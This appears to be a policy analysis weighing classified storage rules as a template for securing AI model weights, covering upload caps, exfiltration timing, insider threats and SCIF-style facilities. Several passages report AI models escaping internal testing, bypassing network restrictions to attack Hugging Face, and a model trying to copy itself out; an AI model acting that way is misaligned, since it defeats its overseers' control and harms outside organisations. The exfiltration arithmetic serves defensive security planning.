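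The new claim applies only to facilities that would have fixed software, few outside connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, using models that have already been trained. The SL5 Standard is mainly meant for a company whose AI does research and helps build its successor. That work requires software that changes constantly.

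NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls and the staff to a related initiative. The title could mislead a buyer, because the draft uses "AI data center" to mean the center's computing environment for most of the document. It recommends physically disconnecting some systems from outside networks, but the passage that the law firm Wiley quotes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* is about keeping training data clean and lawful.

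In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It found that, outside classified settings, these standards rarely require enough protection against electronic emissions. It also drew attention to checkpoints, the portable copies of the weights that a company saves during training so that it can recover from a failure. A storage rule that covered only the finished model would miss them. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's existing controls, the approach the SL5 Standard took a month later.

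The proposals compare with the classified rules as follows:

| Proposal | Timed alarm response | Rated barrier |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL5 benchmark | Only by reference to the SCIF rules | A tamper-resistant enclosure, with no rated time |
| Thiergart and colleagues | 5 or 15 minutes | None for the weights; the SCIF rules bring in an approved lock |
| RAND, inference data centres | None in its summary | None in its summary |
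| Guo and Tomlinson | None; buildings are out of scope | None; buildings are out of scope |
| Foundation for American Innovation | None in its summary | None in its summary |

The SL5 Standard is the only one of the five proposals that includes the classified system's response times in its own text. It doesn't apply the container ratings to the weights, and it mentions GSA-approved containers only to explain what closed storage means.

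### Whether companies have to comply

None of these five documents binds an AI company. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private firms, and the SL5 Standard is a preliminary draft from a non-profit project. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but it states that being named in the acknowledgements doesn't imply endorsement, so their contributions don't commit either company to building Red Zones.

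In a separate report on the government's role, RAND describes some companies' security commitments as voluntary and questions whether self-regulation is adequate under competitive pressure. In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* urged the government to designate AI data centres as critical infrastructure and set federal baselines for their physical security, which suggests that no general baseline already covered them.

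An AI developer with a classified contract must follow the federal storage rule for the government's classified material. The rule usually does not cover the developer's own weights, because it applies to them only if they are classified.

According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, American operators of AI data centres raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, and new sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Shielding and continuous walls are cheaper to include in the original design than to add later. A company that waits for a binding rule may have to install them around machines that are already running.

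## Is the system a template for model weights? The argument premise by premise

The case for using the classified storage rules as a template for protecting model weights rests on five premises:

1. A developer can keep weights in a few known places, as an agency keeps documents.
2. Physical access is a main route of theft.
3. A timed response limits what a thief can take.
4. A developer that learns of a theft can repair much of the damage.
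5. The rules work without the institutions behind them, such as clearances, criminal law and government responders.

The strongest form of the argument for using the system as a template is that the government has worked since at least the 1950s on keeping small physical objects away from well-funded foreign intelligence services, and stored weights fit on a small physical object. The main rules are public and manufacturers already make the equipment, so a developer that adopted both could save years of design work.

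Developers may not have those years to spare. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal syndicates but not foreign intelligence services.

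### Keeping weights in a few places

IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a developer can centralise on secured servers, with research ideas, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. In this respect weights are better suited to a vault than many government secrets, since an officer who has read a war plan can remember its main points.

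The objection is that weights are useful only while the model is running. A popular model runs on many machines at once, often in other companies' data centres. In a discussion under *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Anthropic replied that it applies the same protections in cloud data centres as elsewhere. The critic then asked whether Google, Microsoft or Amazon could extract the weights if their senior executives wanted to. The SCIF rules cover landlords through a formal agreement about the building's controls, but a cloud provider has more power than a landlord because it may run the machines as well as the building.

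Every additional site also gives a thief another chance. If each of n sites has a chance q of losing its copy in a given year, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A thief needs only one copy of the weights. If q, the yearly chance of theft at each site, were 1 percent (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft a year would be about 2 percent with two sites and 18 percent with 20.

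But classified documents have copies too, and the government requires the same protection for each one. That is affordable if there are few places to protect, and a developer has some control over the number. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on weights, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at AI companies doesn't need direct read access to a frontier model's full weights. Researchers can send questions to a model in another building. The cost of protection therefore depends on how many buildings hold a copy, not on the number of GPUs or users.

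The premise therefore holds fairly well for a model that a company uses only internally, and poorly for one that it serves from cloud data centres around the world. It also requires staff to keep weights off their laptops. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, though she expected this to become less common.

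### Physical access as a route of theft

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* sorts attacks on AI systems into nine categories, taken from RAND's earlier report. One is unauthorised physical access. The others include stolen credentials, flaws in access controls, tampering with suppliers' products and bribery. The number of categories doesn't measure how often attackers use each one, but recent incidents also suggest that a locked room is not the main obstacle for attackers.

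*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking control of two employee accounts. A door alarm would not have detected this break-in.

In the same month, the AI platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and OpenAI then disclosed that its own models were responsible. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the models as having escaped internal testing. The storage rules never had to cover this kind of incident. The models attacked other organisations' systems, which is different from stealing their own weights, but a running model might help a thief in a way that a document can't. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, but they leave measures specific to that threat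 for a later version of the SL5 Standard.

Stronger storage doesn't prevent *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. The copier doesn't need the stored weights and can pose as an ordinary customer. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA say China-based AI companies are distilling American frontier models. However, a distilled model is typically much weaker than the original, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), so the weights are still worth stealing.

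Insiders were responsible for nearly all the known thefts of classified material. In the talk, Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. Anne Neuberger was the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets. She told AI Frontiers that the agency "had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats". The NSA began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks and monitored staff for unusual behaviour.

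The reply to all this starts from the observation in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that weights have to leave a data centre either as a physical object or through its network connection. If a developer closes the network route, a thief has to use the physical one, so the value of a stronger room depends on how good the network security already is. Thicker walls would do little for a company that a startup can enter through two employee accounts, but if a company's network is isolated, most of its remaining risk might be physical theft.

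The premise is probably false as a description of how thieves would get at weights today, but it becomes more accurate as a developer closes the other routes. A company can tighten its account security in months, but a secure building takes years, so the company may have to start building before physical security is its weakest point.

The federal rules also require separate approval for the computer, so a developer that copied only the storage rule would leave out part of the government's system.

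### Timed response and fast copying

Copying model weights is trivial for anyone with unthrottled access to them, as AI Frontiers puts it. The five- and 15-minute response times in the SCIF rules are far too long for this kind of theft. Suppose a thief wants one terabyte of weights. Both rates in this table are illustrative:

| | Fast link | Capped link |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 10 gigabytes a second | 1 megabit a second |
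| Time to copy one terabyte | 100 seconds | About 93 days |
| Amount copied in 5 minutes | Three complete copies | 37.5 megabytes, or 0.004 percent |
| Amount copied in 15 minutes | Nine complete copies | 112.5 megabytes, or 0.011 percent |

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it at a million bits a second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. On the fast link, the copy finishes 200 seconds before the guards' five-minute limit. The thief may also be working remotely, in which case the guards won't find them in the building.

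The useful response to a network theft is to cut the connection. Let E be the smallest amount of data worth stealing, B the rate at which it can leave, D the time before anyone notices and R the time needed to cut the link. The defender wins if:

E ÷ B > D + R

The cap therefore acts as a delay rating, here of 93 days. It is better than a container's rating in one way, because a thousand attackers sharing one capped link still need 93 days in total, whereas two people may open a safe in half the time one person would take.

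*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives ten hours as an example of a delay that would clearly be too short. Even 93 days may not be enough against a patient attacker, since IAPS points out that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years. Making the copy take a full year would require a cap of about a quarter of a megabit per second.

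The defender may not need to notice a theft if copying the weights takes long enough. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, divide thefts by speed. A very fast theft is over before people can intervene, while one that takes days or weeks gives an incident team a chance to respond. A theft that takes many months or years may produce a model that is no longer valuable.

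The cap works only if several things hold:

- Hardware enforces the limit, so that an attacker who controls the computers can't raise it.
- No other channel exists, or the limit covers all channels together.
- Nobody can carry out a drive.
- The developer has estimated E correctly, allowing for compression.
- The data that legitimately has to leave is much smaller than the weights.
- Somebody checks the traffic and can cut the link before the time runs out, unless the model will be out of date by then.

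The second condition is easy to underestimate. If the data centre also has a forgotten maintenance connection that carries 100 megabits a second, the combined rate is 101 megabits a second and the transfer takes 22 hours instead of 93 days. Failing the third condition is worse, because someone who walks out with a one-terabyte drive after ten minutes has moved the data about 13,000 times as fast as the capped link would.

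In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt described what this would take. His data centre has thick concrete walls and a single entrance for people, power and data cables. Once training has started, nothing physical leaves except staff, whom guards search and scan on the way out. Staff work in groups that watch each other. Several independent devices, some made by unusual manufacturing processes, count the data on the outgoing cable.

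The cap makes the classified rules useful again. It lengthens a network theft from seconds to months, so stealing a drive becomes the quickest way to take the weights. The walls, searches and door alarms all guard against that. A five-minute response makes much more sense against a burglar who has to reach a rack, pull out a drive and leave than against a file transfer.

Compression could undermine the fourth condition. Brown and colleagues found that it could reduce the time needed for a theft from months to days. If a useful copy is a tenth of the full size, as RAND cautiously assumes it might be, the 93-day rating falls to about nine days.

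The fifth condition is the hardest for a company with many customers. *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter without getting caught?* argues that a data centre can't cap the model's output, because producing output is its purpose. A link of one megabit a second carries 10.8 gigabytes a day. Brown and colleagues assume that a text user receives ten pages a day, which is roughly 30 kilobytes, so the link could serve about 360,000 people. That capacity would be plenty for a government office or a company's own researchers, but very small for a consumer product.

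Text compresses well, which helps the defender. Greenblatt suggests running a weaker model on both sides of the cap and sending only the information needed to correct its guesses. He thinks a hundredfold reduction in data is plausible, though he is "radically uncertain". That would raise the number of users to 36 million. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a stricter version in which the most capable model only answers a weaker model's questions, within a fixed limit on bits, and the weaker model writes the full reply.

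Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that such a limit could cheaply force attackers to get past the building's physical security. He gave about 60 percent to the weaker claim that serious work on compression and limits would be a useful defence. He also pointed out that attackers who control the data centre might use the model there without taking the weights. He considers that less bad than theft but still capable of causing huge problems.

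By May 2025, Anthropic was using a preliminary version of limits on outgoing traffic. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the weights are so large that moving them out would create unusual traffic, which security systems can block. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough to make stealing the weights unnoticed very difficult. The protections were aimed mainly at attackers other than states.

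### What an owner can do after a theft

Discovering a theft is very useful to an agency that can change its codes and plans, but a developer that discovers its weights were stolen can't stop the thief's copy from working. Thiergart added that whoever has the weights can also remove the safety training.

The difference can be large. Let L be the full loss from a theft nobody discovers, s the chance of stopping the thief, d the chance of learning about a theft that succeeds, and r the share of the loss that the owner can then avoid. The expected loss from an attempt is:

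L × (1 − s) × (1 − d × r)

Suppose a storage system stops only 20 percent of thieves but reveals 90 percent of successful thefts. The expected loss is about 15 percent of L for codes, where r might be 0.9, and about 73 percent for weights, where r might be 0.1. These values are invented, but they show why the same safe could be adequate for codes and poor for weights.

The first of two good replies is that the government also keeps secrets it can't change. Even with immediate warning, it couldn't have made the nuclear weapons data on the missing Los Alamos drives useless. The classified system already holds such secrets, although the general storage rule doesn't set a separate standard for them.

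The other reply is that r isn't zero. A developer that knows its model has been stolen can warn the government and the organisations the thief might attack with it. They could then fix software flaws the model is good at finding. Brown and colleagues tested hidden marks in the weights that would let a developer prove where a stolen copy came from, and found them cheap and effective. The marks wouldn't disable the copy but could support a prosecution or sanctions. The value of a stolen model also falls as better ones appear.

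Tampering is a separate case. Nevo warns that a foreign adversary could plant backdoors in an AI system and use them in wartime. A developer that finds a backdoor can restore a clean copy, so detection is almost as useful as it is when a code is stolen.

The premise is therefore mostly wrong for theft. Storing weights in an equivalent of the Class 6 container, which has no forced-entry rating, would be a mistake, because a thief who leaves obvious damage still has a working model. Against tampering, resistance to covert and surreptitious entry matters as much for weights as it does for classified material.

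### Rules without the institutions

Thousands of private companies already follow the classified rules, but they do so under government oversight that a developer protecting its own unclassified weights doesn't have by default. Defence contractors' employees hold government clearances, a federal agency approves their rooms, and the companies have to report incidents. Their compliance therefore doesn't show that a developer could follow the same rules without that oversight.

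Clearances are the hardest part to replace. The standard government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Thiergart argued that the clearance process is too slow for the industry and that companies can't replace the many non-citizens in critical technical jobs. She wanted new screening that would treat foreign researchers as an asset if they pass.

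Another gap is in reporting. IAPS found that most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents. OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government. An intelligence agency might have been better placed to judge that. Someone who stole weights could be prosecuted under American trade-secret law, but only if prosecutors learned of the theft.

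Companies are building substitutes. AI developers have been recruiting from American intelligence, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to weights. Guards are a smaller problem than they may seem, because even defence contractors can rely on private guards or the local police. For screening, Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already sets rules for that industry's staff. He suggests that the government develop a process for AI companies and change employment law if necessary.

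Companies also have financial and competitive reasons not to tighten security alone. Nevo argues that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft, and that heavy spending on security puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals don't match it. Anthropic described a similar "collective action problem" when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its previous policy had committed it to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Defence firms don't have this problem when they compete for a classified contract, because every bidder has to meet the same rules.

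Government institutions don't guarantee security either. IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems, so a developer with real clearances and federal inspectors would be better protected but still vulnerable.

The premise fails at the highest levels of protection and roughly holds below them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that companies could reach the middle level of protection for research ideas with measures that security-conscious firms already use. They think some measures at the top two levels might require government help.

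### Borrowing values and borrowing the method

A developer can copy values from the classified system, such as the five- and 15-minute response times, or the method that produced its ratings for containers and locks.

The values are easy to copy, but they are hard to justify because the regulation gives no reasons for them and they apply to people who have to break into a room and handle papers. They are a reasonable starting point for guarding the doors of a data centre, but a thief with a fast network link could copy the complete weights three times within the five-minute limit.

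The method has four parts that could carry over.

**Tested and listed products.** Network encryption equipment already has something similar to GSA's list of tested safes, and the SL5 Standard requires that equipment to have federal validation. Nobody publishes such a list for devices that cap outgoing data or for AI chips that resist physical attack. A useful rating for a data cap would state the most data it can let through while testers control every computer behind it, and how many days they spent trying to defeat it. Nevo proposes that a federal agency maintain facilities for testing AI hardware in this way. The general security control behind the SL5 Standard's cap also calls for regular tests of whether data can get out, but the draft lets each company decide how often to run them.

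**Separate ratings for detected and undetected access.** Data caps could have separate times for detected and undetected theft, as container labels do. Rinberg and colleagues check a model's answers against what the model should have produced, which forces a thief to choose between getting caught and leaking data very slowly. They estimate that this reduces the rate of undetected theft at least a hundredfold. If that applied to the illustrative one-megabit link, the label would read:

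| Kind of theft | Minimum time for one terabyte |
|---|---|
| The thief doesn't mind detection | 93 days |
| The thief has to stay undetected | 25 years |

The first figure would deserve more weight than it gets on a safe, because weights keep working after the owner finds out.

**Explicit exchanges between measures.** A standard for weights could let a site trade the cap against the checks on outgoing traffic. Suppose the rule was that somebody must review the total at least once in the time a thief would need for a copy a tenth of the full size. For one terabyte, the permitted combinations would be:

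| Cap | Time for the whole model | Longest interval between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 2.5 years | 93 days |

A site that needed more bandwidth could have it if it reviewed more often. The interval between reviews is an upper limit, since staff also need time to act on what they find. Each row follows from a stated assumption, so a critic could dispute the assumed tenth and recalculate the table. Nobody can do that with the 15-minute response time in the federal rule. Security in depth is the part of the federal scheme not to copy, because it lets an official accept an unwatched fence and a patrolled base as equivalent.

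**Withdrawal of approval.** A rating for a data cap would go out of date much sooner than GSA's ratings for containers, because it depends on how far a thief can compress the weights, and a single research result can change that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include mandatory hardware replacement intervals among the measures for their second-highest level. An approval that expired after two or three years unless the equipment was retested would suit AI equipment better than one that lasted for decades.

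Copying the method takes longer than copying the values, and it needs an organisation with the authority to test, list and delist. If that organisation kept parts of its testing secret, as GSA does, outsiders couldn't check its results either.

### For and against SCIF-type AI facilities

Supporters of purpose-built secure facilities think nothing less would work. Nevo writes that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI while defending it against the most capable states. He wants the government to build and own data centres designed for this purpose, and to have them run through partnerships like those at the national laboratories. The Defense Department would provide physical security, and the intelligence agencies would provide counterintelligence.

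The July incident at Hugging Face gave supporters another argument. OpenAI's models bypassed network restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, and four services were compromised in all. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) cites security experts who say that tests of the most capable models may need a completely isolated environment. Their view supports the isolated network more than the acoustic walls.

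**Cost.** Nevo puts the price of full-scale facilities at tens of billions of dollars. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), which covers the Financial Times report, also warns that stronger security could cost OpenAI and Anthropic heavily. IAPS says American operators were planning to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centres. The industry as a whole can therefore afford the facilities, but a single company might not choose to pay its share while its rivals spent the money on more chips.

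**Speed of research.** The critics' case is strongest here. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would leave for a startup. Thiergart, who later became the SL5 Standard's lead author, made much the same point about moving engineers to the desert. She added that the government's extreme separation of information between teams would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She wanted to reuse government methods where possible and adapt or replace the rest.

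Nevo says the critics misunderstand the proposal. He told AI Frontiers that putting a whole company in a SCIF is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested", and that only small groups working directly on the weights would have to follow the strict rules. He accepts that most of them would dislike it. His answer is convincing for weights but weaker for research ideas, which people outside the SCIF would carry in their heads. It also assumes that the rules would cover a smaller area than in the SL5 draft, which includes ordinary researchers' offices.

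**Effectiveness.** When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how to protect research ideas, opinion split roughly by career. Some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that compartmented facilities, shielding and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money. Most from the intelligence community thought such measures were essential against states. Both groups may be generalising from the attacks they know best, since corporate security engineers mostly deal with stolen passwords while intelligence officers are trained to worry about listening devices.

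Whether they emphasised security or productivity, the same experts generally agreed that strong security was necessary and would be expensive. They differed on whether the benefit justified the expense for a particular organisation, which depends on how dangerous or valuable its models are. A developer whose model can do the work of its own research staff has much more to lose than one whose chatbot is slightly better than the free alternatives.

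Neither side has results from a working SL5 facility, but Nevo's plan would produce some. It begins with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones, and it includes quarterly test attacks led by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA. The attackers could use physical intrusion, unknown software flaws and real insider credentials. If they repeatedly stole the weights, the government would find out before spending tens of billions on the full-scale version.
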